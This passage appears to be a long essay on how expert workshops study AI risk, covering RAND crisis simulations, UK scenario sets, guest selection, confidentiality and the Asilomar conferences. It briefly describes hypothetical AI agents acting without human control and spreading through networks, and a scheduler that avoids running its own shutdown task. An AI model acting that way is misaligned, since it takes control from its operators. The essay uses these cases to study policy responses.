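The conflicts in the first study also had only a few parties and a short list of possible outcomes. In a game about an AI race, players invent their own actions, a facilitator judges the consequences, and the technology does not exist yet. Green's results are therefore a reason to study how players react to one another, but they do little to support the rest of the story. More than a third of his role-play groups reached the wrong decision, so it is also risky to run a game only once.

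### Simulated councils

In a simulated council, all the participants are on the same side and advise the same leader. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, the participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, who advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.)

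Ten to 16 people take part for two hours, without any preparation. A specialist briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what it means and what to recommend. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the committee's advice does not change what happens next. This makes it easier to compare runs, but participants never find out whether their advice would have worked.

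*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The research's donors included Jaan Tallinn, who also helped pay for the Arizona workshop. In the first briefing, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack with no one controlling them. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, for no known reason.

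In every run, the advice depended on who participants thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so participants wanted a faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

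Participants unsurprisingly cared about who the attacker was, since RAND's scenario left the attacker's identity unknown. The more useful finding is that the possible responses conflict badly. Participants in one run also noticed that an AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate any response.

The four runs had 50 participants. Seven were current or former principals (senior decision-makers) and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. One run had no principals and nine junior analysts, while another consisted entirely of people with government experience. Smith and colleagues often say that a point came up in all the exercises, but they do not separate the officials' views from the analysts', so it is hard to tell whether the two groups saw the crisis differently.

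A note-taker records each discussion. RAND's analysts then list the issues on which the advice depended, the capabilities participants wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, that might have helped. The note-takers and analysts inferred some of these needs from the discussion. The lists for Robot Insurgency contain seven capabilities, including backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, and five playbooks.

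Participants in the exercise did not have to find the money for any of this. RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as letting participants trace the attack quickly. That should test a capability better than asking people whether they want it.

In Green's drug company case, all the role-players played members of the company's board, and nobody represented the consumers. They still predicted the board's decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judgement. A simulated committee may therefore be a fairly good guide to how a real committee would lean. But if nobody plays Beijing, it cannot show how Beijing would answer a call for help.

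In the autumn of 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has since put the number of runs in the hundreds. Besides Robot Insurgency, the series includes Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. A recurring theme across six runs was the need for a credible way to check such claims.

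In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus that someone designed with AI and accidentally released. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, a question that hardly arises when the AI itself is the attacker.

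RAND has also held exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. It suggests that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information.

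### Scenario sets

A scenario set describes several contrasting futures for people to compare. Its writers usually start by listing factors that are both important and uncertain. Each factor becomes an axis with a low end and a high end. If the two axes are how capable AI becomes and how many people have access to it, combining the ends gives four futures: powerful and widely available, powerful and closely held, weak and widely available, and weak and closely held. The writers then work out what each would be like to live in.

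Every extra axis doubles the number of combinations, so with five axes there are already 32. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, has five axes and scores each from 1 to 5, which allows 3,125. No official could use that many, and a lot of them would make little sense. GO-Science wrote up five:

| Axis | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
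|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Scenarios with the same capability score can describe very different futures. Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both have a capability score of 5. In the first, anyone can download powerful but unreliable models, and misuse and accidents do serious damage. In the second, access is narrow, and the systems seem much safer and are rapidly becoming part of the economy and daily life. One system may be so general that nobody can test it for every use.

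GO-Science left new UK government policies out of all five scenarios so that officials could add their own and test how well they would work, which it calls "stress-testing". A rule that every developer of advanced AI must have a licence, for example, would be fairly easy to enforce in the Knife's Edge scenario, where access is limited. It would be much harder to enforce in the Wild West, where many different groups run AI systems, including authoritarian states. Similarly, GO-Science said that open models may need rules for anyone who adapts or uses them as well as for their original creators. It also suggested two other exercises: choosing a desirable future and working backwards to a plan, and testing existing plans against sudden shocks.

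The choice of combinations can mislead people who compare the scenarios. In this set, safety scores 1 or 2 wherever access is wide, and 4 or 5 wherever it is narrow. An official who compared the five might conclude that wide access causes the danger, when the writers had chosen to pair the two. Global cooperation never scores above 3, so officials cannot use the set to see how much a strong treaty would help, although GO-Science recommends closer international collaboration.

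GO-Science left out futures that were mostly pleasant, because most of the experts it consulted thought that governments would have to act to reduce the risks and secure the benefits. It then commissioned research on what the public thought of the scenarios. Participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, perhaps partly because of what they had been given to read. GO-Science also admitted that it had worked quickly to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and might have missed some evidence.

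Scenario sets can also involve live exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which explores a range of possible futures, came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. But comparing futures is not enough, as Pierre Wack found when his first set of scenarios at Shell gave managers nothing they could use to make a decision. Officials will probably get more from a set if they bring a particular policy to test.

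### Matching the format to the aim

If organisers want to find out how something could fail, participants must be free to surprise them. Panels like Arizona's allow this because specialists can attack any step in a text. Open role-play also gives some participants a reason to attack. In Intelligence Rising, teams that had neglected their security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their research, and that they had lost the lead they had built over the whole game. RAND's format is less suitable for this because the briefing already includes the main failure.

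A simulated council is probably the best way for officials to practise making decisions, especially if they hold the posts they are playing. They can usually spare the two hours it takes, and in a real crisis they would also have to give advice without enough information. Negotiators would get better practice from a role-play with opponents who can refuse an offer or break a promise.

To compare policies, organisers need to keep something constant. With a scenario set, they can try one policy in several futures. With a scripted council, they can repeat the same crisis and change what the participants have available, as RAND intends to do. Free role-play is less suitable because two games with different policies will also differ in their players, the facilitator's decisions and the dice rolls. Organisers would have to run many games before they could attribute a difference in outcomes to the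 policy.

Running a scenario again may be cheaper than it sounds. Green estimated that an experienced person needs about a week to write a good description of a conflict, and that each role-play then costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time. His figures assume student players, and senior officials' time is far more expensive, but the organisers still only have to write the scenario once.

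## Who is invited and why the doors are closed

Whatever the format, the guest list determines much of what a workshop can discover. If none of the 30 guests at a private meeting knows how a nuclear early-warning system works, nobody will notice if the scenario describes it incorrectly, and no outsider will be there to point out the mistake.

### What each profession adds

Experts who write about AI's future from within a single discipline tend to make good arguments but poor predictions. Avin thinks this is partly because they consider only some of the relevant factors. Economists, for example, concentrate on jobs and productivity, and risk analysts on how catastrophes could happen. Mixing disciplines should help, provided the organisers know what each kind of expert is likely to miss.

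Computer scientists can say whether a system could do what the scenario requires. They are less reliable about the fields where AI is applied. Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, described the pattern in a paper for a July 2025 workshop, reprinted in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). AI researchers expect a revolution, specialists in the other field point to complications that will slow it down, and either group can be wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years. Stephenson counted this as a failed prediction, although about a year of the ten-year period remained.

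It also matters which computer scientists come. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) describes a workshop in Singapore where an AI practitioner complained that the guests did not represent the people who build machine-learning systems, who he said have technical concerns and rarely think about philosophy or ethics. An open invitation won't fix this, because most of the developers who accept will be those who already worry.

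Security specialists know what attackers bother to do, which helps correct scenarios in which every attacker is ingenious. At the July 2025 workshop, one participant said that criminals make plenty of money without AI and will not build new tools while the old ones work. But reasoning from current behavior can also mislead, because today's criminals are a poor guide to what people will try once the new tools cost almost nothing.

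Officials know how their institutions work and how slowly they move. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where participants with government experience explained that much of the military's equipment is too old to run AI. The American nuclear command network alone contains more than 200 separate programmes. A workshop needs more than one official, however, because their judgments can differ. Some participants thought that national leaders, who tend to be older, would be slow to trust AI, while others said that leaders often accept it more readily than the people below them.

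Officials often lack a way to judge claims about the technology. Participants in the July workshop called this a shortage of "translation capacity", since the expertise is concentrated in a few private companies while the responsibility falls to understaffed public bodies. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, which covers a meeting of 20 specialists in July 2026, reports that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons and that governments need to learn more about how companies design and deploy their systems.

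### Why physicists?

Physicists are less obvious invitees, since AI is not a branch of physics. But a physicist ran the programme that hosted the Arizona workshop, and another sat on more of its teams than anyone else.

The atomic bomb is much of the explanation. Scientists who had built it founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945 because they believed technical people have a duty to ensure that their work benefits humankind. Veterans of the same project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Physicists therefore have a long tradition of asking what governments will do with a discovery, and some of their colleagues have spent their careers working on treaties, inspections and false alarms.

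The Doomsday Clock itself is weaker evidence of expertise. A panel sets its time by judgement, without a formula. In January 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, and the Future of Life Institute used that figure in the title of *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*. Physicists evidently know how to draw attention to a danger, but estimating the danger takes a different skill.

Laureates also have standing with governments. In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war and adopted a declaration, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. A laureate's name will bring officials to a meeting even when the subject is far from the prize-winning work. This helps organisers but is a little dangerous, because the other guests may defer to the laureate on that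 subject too.

A more mundane reason is that physicists invite other physicists. The Future of Life Institute pays for many of these meetings, and two of its founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, are physicists.

Expertise in physics may carry over to AI because physicists are used to building simple models of complicated systems and making rough estimates, which helps when a scenario depends on how much computing power an attack would need. Physicists have also changed fields successfully before. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, credits mathematicians, physicists and chemists with enlivening the early study of genes. One of them, Leo Szilard, had worked on the atomic bomb before he studied viruses that infect bacteria. But Szilard and the others spent years working in biology, far longer than a guest has at a weekend workshop.

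One argument for saying no is that physicists can be wrong about AI. In 1997 an astrophysicist at Princeton said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best human players at Go, but it took only 19. Stephenson uses this as an example of a specialist underestimating AI, though it is a better example of a physicist misjudging a field outside his own. Nuclear experience may also mislead. Pugwash warns that the old arms control models cannot simply be transferred to AI, because it is a general-purpose technology and private companies do much of the development.

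Experience of nuclear policy seems to carry over in part, but knowledge of physics seems to carry over little. An organiser who wants the nuclear lessons would do well to invite physicists who have worked on arms control, though a retired negotiator would be almost as useful.

### Four kinds of privacy

Many organisers who want privacy use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that adopted it in 1927, according to Resources for the Future's *Chatham House Rule*. It can apply to all or part of a meeting. Chatham House states that participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who took part. For example, a guest may write that somebody at the meeting thinks the ministry has no plan, but not that the deputy minister said so or was there.

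Other versions of the Rule circulate. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, from an Estonian defence think tank, adds that participants may not say they got the information at the meeting. Two guests could agree to the Rule but understand it differently, so organisers would do well to read their version aloud. Chatham House holds some meetings "off the record" when it considers the Rule too lenient.

People often call a meeting "secret" when only one of four separate limits applies.

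*Private attendance* means that the organisers choose who comes. The Rule covers what guests may say afterwards, and either can apply without the other. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* took registrations through a public web page in 2026 but held its discussion under the Rule.

The Rule prohibits attributing remarks to speakers, but organisers interpret it loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum held under the Rule in September 2025 and names two members of Congress who attended. Both men may well have agreed to be named, and the paper attributes no remarks to either of them.

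Organisers decide separately whether to publish workshop materials, because the Rule does not cover them. The Federation published the papers that guests had read before the September forum. The Arizona organisers could have done the same with their briefing book.

*Classified content* is protected by law, so an official who reveals it may go to prison, whereas a guest who breaks the Chatham House Rule may lose future invitations. Few scenario workshops involve classified material, and the Federation's February 2025 meeting was explicitly unclassified. This limits what a workshop can establish. The February participants knew of no American guidance for deciding where AI may enter nuclear command, but people without access to secret documents cannot rule out that such guidance exists.

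### The case for closing the doors

The argument for confidentiality has three premises, and they are not equally good.

The best-known reason for closing the doors is that officials speak freely only in private. A civil servant who admits in public that her department has no plan for a cyberattack may read about it in the next day's paper, so she says something reassuring instead. This is plausible, but the usual evidence for it is testimony from people who host private meetings. Chatham House says the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, helps to break down barriers, and Resources for the Future says groups learn more candid information under it. Neither gives figures. A test would compare similar meetings with and without the Rule and count, say, how often officials admit to a weakness.

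The objection is that privacy also keeps outsiders from checking what participants say, which makes it easier for officials to exaggerate. The remark about criminals who do well without AI came from "one participant", and a reader can't tell whether that person investigates cybercrime or sells software to prevent it.

Another premise behind closed doors is that people can drop a half-formed idea in private but feel bound to defend it in public. This seems right, and it matters a lot in a workshop, where most early ideas will be bad. But the guests have to notice that an idea is bad before they can drop it. If organisers invite people who already agree, the group may keep a weak idea because everybody likes it, or drop a good one because nobody does. Inviting a few well-informed critics solves much of this problem without compromising confidentiality.

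The last premise is that dangerous details should stay private. Almost everyone would prefer that a biologist not explain on television how to make a virus more infectious. But this only justifies withholding a few paragraphs, and organisers can easily stretch it to cover the guest list, the funders and the advice that guests later give to ministers. People who have to live under the resulting rules then cannot find out who argued for them. Organisers could publish the guest list, funders and advice without revealing the dangerous details.

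### Asilomar, 1975

The most famous test of these arguments is the Asilomar conference of February 1975 on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). The previous year, a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. One fear was that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumour virus. About 150 people came to Asilomar to decide whether and how to resume the experiments.

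Berg asked for suggestions but chose the final list himself. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they limited attendance to get the frankest possible analysis of the risks. They invited scientists picked by the session chairs, people doing or considering the research under discussion, and experts with special knowledge, so most of the people deciding on the restrictions would have to work under them. They counted 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media, though Fredrickson lists only 16 journalists.

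The list had a serious gap in expertise on infection. After one panel proposed strict rules for experiments with bacteria, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience of this. They knew how to splice genes but knew little about infection, the danger they had met to discuss. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting also lacked ecologists with a global point of view.

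The few outsiders had a large effect. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over laboratory rules. Alexander Capron, a panel member, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the panel warned the scientists that people with less knowledge and less sympathy would step in. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists determined to reach an agreement of their own. The organisers stayed up that night to write one.

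Under a clever compromise, reporters could attend everything and record it for their own use, but they agreed to file no stories until the conference ended and not to broadcast the tapes. Participants could therefore change their minds during the week without press coverage of their earlier views, and some did. The panel on animal viruses first produced a short report with one dissenter, Andrew Lewis, who wanted researchers to wait for safer carrier organisms. A day later it endorsed biological as well as physical safeguards, and all eight members signed. The public still learned who had argued for what, so delaying reports may be enough to protect half-formed ideas without keeping them secret permanently.

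Asilomar also offers a little evidence on candour. Any speaker could ask the organisers to stop their official tape, and nobody did. James Watson, who had a Nobel Prize for co-discovering the structure of DNA and ran his own laboratory, swore in front of the whole meeting that nobody could even measure the risks. But a junior official with a career to protect might have kept quiet.

### What stayed off the agenda

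The organisers chose to deal with biological hazards and leave ethics aside, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the historian Susan Wright. Wright objects that this turned a social question into a technical one, which scientists could then claim as their own. Berg had warned that if the recommendations looked self-serving, somebody else might impose standards. Critics can take that as evidence that he was managing appearances, though he was also arguing for stricter rules.

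Participants saw one challenge to the arrangement, an open letter circulated by the activist group Science for the People. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. Some molecular biologists helped write the letter. The conference never formally discussed it.

The Asilomar conference did not discuss biological weapons either. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. But the Soviet Union had just begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. A better agenda probably would not have exposed this, but a discussion of misuse might at least have made others think about it.

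The more awkward omission was that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique for joining DNA. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb, a biologist and historian of genetics, thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The three premises for closed doors cover dangerous details, half-formed ideas and officials' confessions, but not a financial interest that the people voting had good reason to want to know about.

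However, there is no sign that the patent decided the outcome. Stanley Cohen, one of the two scientists behind the technique, voted against the final statement, complaining that he could not support it without seeing the wording.

He had a point about the procedure, since participants received the organisers' overnight draft on the last morning and had until noon to debate it. Only four or five people opposed it in the final show of hands. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Most research could resume if laboratories used sealed facilities or weakened organisms that could not survive outside, depending on the risk. The NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978.

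So a list that one man had decided on led to national rules within a week. A public agency still had to adopt those rules, and the scientists had stopped their own experiments though no law required it. The experts' agreement did not settle the matter, and five years of town meetings, draft laws and lawsuits seeking to ban the research followed.

Historians still disagree about how to interpret Asilomar. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports three accounts from the historian Luis Campos: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Watson came to hold something like the second view during the conference. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH a few months later and was not a neutral judge, argued that critics should consider only what people knew at the time. By that standard, the absence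 of any disaster since does not prove that the rules were unnecessary, but the narrow guest list and the patent remain fair criticisms because the organisers knew about both.

### The 2025 anniversary

Fifty years later, Campos and his co-organisers brought more than 300 people from six continents to Asilomar. They deliberately included most of the groups the first conference had left out: social scientists, critics of genetic engineering, Indigenous representatives, participants from China and the global South, and 60 younger researchers. They also put biological weapons on the agenda. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Connecticut Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers should not be the only ones with a say, and that the technology was now too widespread for a few experts to control.

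A wider guest list made agreement harder. The meeting led to 27 "entreaties" rather than one statement and a vote. Each needed the support of about 30 people, or a tenth of those present. Cobb, who attended, says that participants had drafted nearly 30 entreaties, so this threshold excluded very few. Two entreaties on using genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on both sides.

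Diversity may not explain all of this. The participants in 1975 had a single question, paused experiments to resume and an NIH committee ready to act, while those in 2025 had five broad themes and no regulator waiting for an answer.

Inviting people did not guarantee that their subject would come up, either. The organisers had flagged research that makes viruses more dangerous, and critics of gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) attended, but Cobb recalls little or no discussion of these topics. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetic engineering, pointed out that the meeting was again closed, with selected participants. A critic who attended complained on GMWatch that supporters of weaker rules had made ample use of the microphones.

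### A current case

Organisers now combine a mixed guest list with a single funder, as the Federation of American Scientists did for its workshops on AI and global risk. Between February 2025 and May 2026 the Federation held meetings on AI and nuclear command, biology, cybersecurity, military systems and artificial general intelligence. The first had 30 guests from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The July 2025 workshop had about 50, and the September forum in the US Capitol about 80.

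The Future of Life Institute funded the series and ran it in partnership with the Federation. One of its employees, Hamza Chaudhry, wrote one of the three papers that guests read before the July workshop. The institute had its own view about what the guests should worry about. That doesn't make the paper wrong, but helping to frame the questions gave the institute more influence than funding alone would have.

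The institute also supported a December 2024 meeting on AI and nuclear command, according to *High-Level Roundtable* from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an April 2025 scenario workshop in Washington where more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society figures discussed the same subject. With the Federation's, that makes three meetings on a very specialised topic in just over four months. They probably shared some guests, and if so, similar conclusions from all three would be weaker evidence than they seem.

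Readers depend heavily on the organisers' account of the discussions. The Federation often writes that participants "broadly agreed" without saying how many did, and its policy options come partly from its own later analysis. It states clearly that participants do not necessarily endorse these options. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if a discussion were misreported, which would be more serious than the obvious but harmless mistake in the report on the September forum. The introduction to that report describes a June meeting on biology instead, apparently because somebody copied the text from another report.

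The project's final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), describes three views of AI: that the excitement is mostly hype, that AI is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. The analysis relies mainly on the last two because, according to the Federation, global risks are easiest to see from those positions. That is reasonable, but it also means that the people least worried about catastrophe had the least influence on the framework.

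The series ended in May 2026 with a gala in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced that it would give awards there to two senators who were sponsoring AI bills and to the head of an AI industry body. By then, private discussion had become fairly open advocacy. The Federation discloses the institute's funding at the front of its reports, so readers can take it into account, which the voters at Asilomar could not do with the patent.

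## What "shared understanding" means

Organisers of workshops that bring together, say, a physicist, a programmer and a civil servant usually hope that participants will understand one another better afterwards. That could mean at least five different things, and a workshop may achieve one without achieving any of the others.

### Five things the phrase can cover

A town committee on flooding can illustrate shared understanding, and is easier to picture than a committee on AI. After a few meetings, its members have a *common vocabulary*. They all know that a "hundred-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and could happen twice in a decade. They have a *common picture of causes*: heavy rain in the hills raises the river, the river overflows at the old mill, and the pumps stop when the substation floods. They also *know who knows what*, so anybody with a question about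 the pumps calls the right engineer.

The committee may still lack *agreement on facts and probabilities*. The hydrologist thinks the chance of a flood at the mill in the next ten years is about 10%, based on the old records. The engineer thinks it is 30%, because developers have paved over so much of the valley. The committee may also lack *agreement on action*, since one member wants a higher bank and another wants the town to buy the 40 lowest houses.

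People can reasonably be said to have a shared understanding when they use the same terms, can state one another's reasoning correctly and know where they disagree. The members of this committee meet that standard. *Convergence*, a narrowing of the differences between people's stated judgements, is a separate matter. Understandably, officials often want convergence too. Avin warns that disagreement between experts can paralyse their audience, and that others can exploit this. But even without convergence, a mayor who learns that the experts differ because of the paving knows what to find out next.

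The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, held three workshops on AI safety, starting in the autumn of 2015, and invited 20 to 25 people to each. According to *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, the participants at first knew the experts in their own field but not the people in other fields who were working on similar problems. Some wanted to align the goals of future superintelligent machines with human values, while others had spent more than a decade trying to make ordinary robots sensitive to ethics. After two days together, they presumably knew whom to contact in the other fields.

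David Roscoe, the only layperson present, noticed a tension throughout the discussions between the people who build AI and the lawyers, ethicists and others who worry about its effects. The outsiders feared having to trust the insiders to make the right decisions for everyone, and a person can recognize someone's expertise without trusting them to do that.

People can also agree without understanding each other. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, describes how mathematicians had struggled since the late nineteenth century to count the curves of various types that fit on a certain geometrical object. By 1990, two Norwegians had used a computer to count the third-degree curves and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists working on string theory got 317,206,375. Neither group could understand the other's methods. The Norwegians then found and fixed an error in their program, and got the physicists'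 answer. The two groups agreed on the number before they shared a vocabulary or an idea of why it was right. Very few questions at a workshop on disasters have an answer that anyone can check this way.

### Boundary objects

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer used the early history of a museum to explain how people can work together when they don't agree. Annie Alexander founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to run it. Grinnell wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed many animal specimens with exact records of where and when each was caught. Alexander wanted to preserve a record of a California that was disappearing. The amateur collectors liked camping and conservation. The trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade them not to kill animals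 by hitting them on the head, which broke the skulls. The university liked the prestige, as long as Alexander paid for the museum.

These people never agreed on what the museum was for. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) gives two reasons why it succeeded anyway. First, Grinnell standardised the methods. Collectors filled in the same form for every animal, which they could do without knowing any evolutionary theory. Second, the groups shared *boundary objects*, things that several groups can use together while each interprets them in its own way. California was one. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but divided the state into ecological "life zones". The specimens were another, since a trapper saw a skin as merchandise and Grinnell saw it as evidence.

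A scenario text could work in the same way. If Star and Griesemer are right, specialists can use one productively without agreeing on why it matters, as long as it leaves details for each of them to fill in but fixes enough that they are still discussing the same events. The organisers will probably also need something like Grinnell's forms, such as a rule that every team must name the step it would break and say how.

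Almost any document means different things to different readers, so calling a scenario a boundary object may explain very little. Star came to share some of this concern. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!"), Star (2010) complains that people who borrowed the idea mostly kept the part about flexible interpretation. They neglected the way groups go back and forth between a loose common version of the object and a precise version of their own. A weekend workshop leaves little time for that, because participants would have to take the scenario home, work out their part of it properly and bring it back. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a guide to the concept, suggests that people who try to engineer such objects may concentrate on the object and lose sight of the process that produces it. An organiser would make this mistake by spending months on a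 briefing book and only an afternoon planning the discussion.

The museum study also has a bias, which it acknowledges. The archives contain far more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the trappers, so the story comes mostly from the people in charge. Most accounts of workshops have the same problem.

### Trading zones

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, asked how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers manage to do physics together when they have their own journals and conferences and often mean different things by the same word. In *Trading Zone*, he compares them to peoples who trade. I might trade you a statuette that is a religious object to me and an ornament to you. We have to agree on the trade, but not on what the statuette means. Peoples who trade regularly also develop a simplified shared language. It may start as a few words of jargon, grow into a pidgin and, if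 it lasts, become a creole, a full language that children can grow up speaking. Galison thinks biochemistry began as something like a pidgin between biology and chemistry and is now a creole.

His main case is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940 to develop radar. Physicists worked there at neighbouring desks with electrical engineers, one of whom had recorded sound for a Hollywood studio. Microwaves have wavelengths about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the usual circuit theory did not work for them. Physicists could start from the fundamental equations of electromagnetism, but solving them afresh for every part was too slow a way to design equipment.

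The engineers had long handled awkward devices such as loudspeakers by replacing them in calculations with an imaginary simple circuit that would give the same output for the same input. They ignored everything else about the device. Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist, learned to do this for microwave parts. The result was new to both engineers and physicists, and both could calculate with it. After the war, Schwinger again left out whatever did not affect the measurement when he worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. That work won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

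On this account, workshop participants should make the most progress when they have a narrow task that none of them can do alone, and they should need a lot of time. One physicist at the laboratory wrote that seminars seldom went into enough detail to mean much and that written reports were either too detailed or unread. He wanted the different specialists to work in the same group. Scenario workshops consist largely of seminars and written reports. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, which also draws on the radar project, argues that such projects practically have to create a language between the fields, which the people who built radar had nearly five years to do.

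The language may not last, either. Soldiers and civilians in the Korean War developed pidgins of Korean and English, and some disappeared when the fighting ended. A workshop's private jargon will probably disappear too unless a joint project keeps the participants talking.

Critics object that "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals, though some parties usually have far more power than others. Galison replies that the radio engineers had much less prestige than the physicists and still changed how physicists did their most abstract work. He accepts that if the gap were big enough, the weaker side would contribute nothing. His reply works for radar because the physicists could not build it without the engineers, and there was a war on. Funders and Nobel laureates at a workshop do not depend on a junior guest in this way.

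### Epistemic communities

In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) uses the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts whom governments recognise as authorities and who share values, causal beliefs, policy aims and standards for judging evidence. When officials face a complicated technical problem, they may not know what is in their country's interest, and Haas argues that the experts they turn to can help define it.

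*Do regimes matter?* (Haas, 1989) argues that the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1970s agreement to protect the sea from pollution, gave influence to a group of experts in several countries. These experts then steered their governments towards new objectives, and the countries' policies became more alike.

If this is how experts influence policy, a workshop will do so only if its participants leave agreeing on the causes and on a plan, and if some government is uncertain enough to ask them. That is much more agreement than Berkeley's trappers or the radar engineers needed. So a meeting of people who already think alike may influence policy more than a workshop that is good at exposing disagreement, whether or not the like-minded group is right.

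Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that the idea had hardly developed since 1992 and that most studies looked only at groups of scientists, in single cases. This is a serious weakness because any treaty on a technical subject will involve experts in some way, so a string of successes cannot show that the experts caused them. Researchers would also need cases in which the experts agreed and governments ignored them. The stage they study matters too, since experts who help to start an agreement may have little say in how it runs. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, therefore examined the operation of the Mediterranean plan separately from its origin. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, looking back 40 years after Mediterranean cooperation began, still found the concept highly relevant.

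### One scenario, three readers

In the data-centre scheduler scenario from the Arizona briefing book, software that assigns tasks to a company's machines starts filling them with its own learning runs and ends up never running the task that would shut it down. A machine-learning researcher, a regulator and a physicist could each find this interesting for different reasons.

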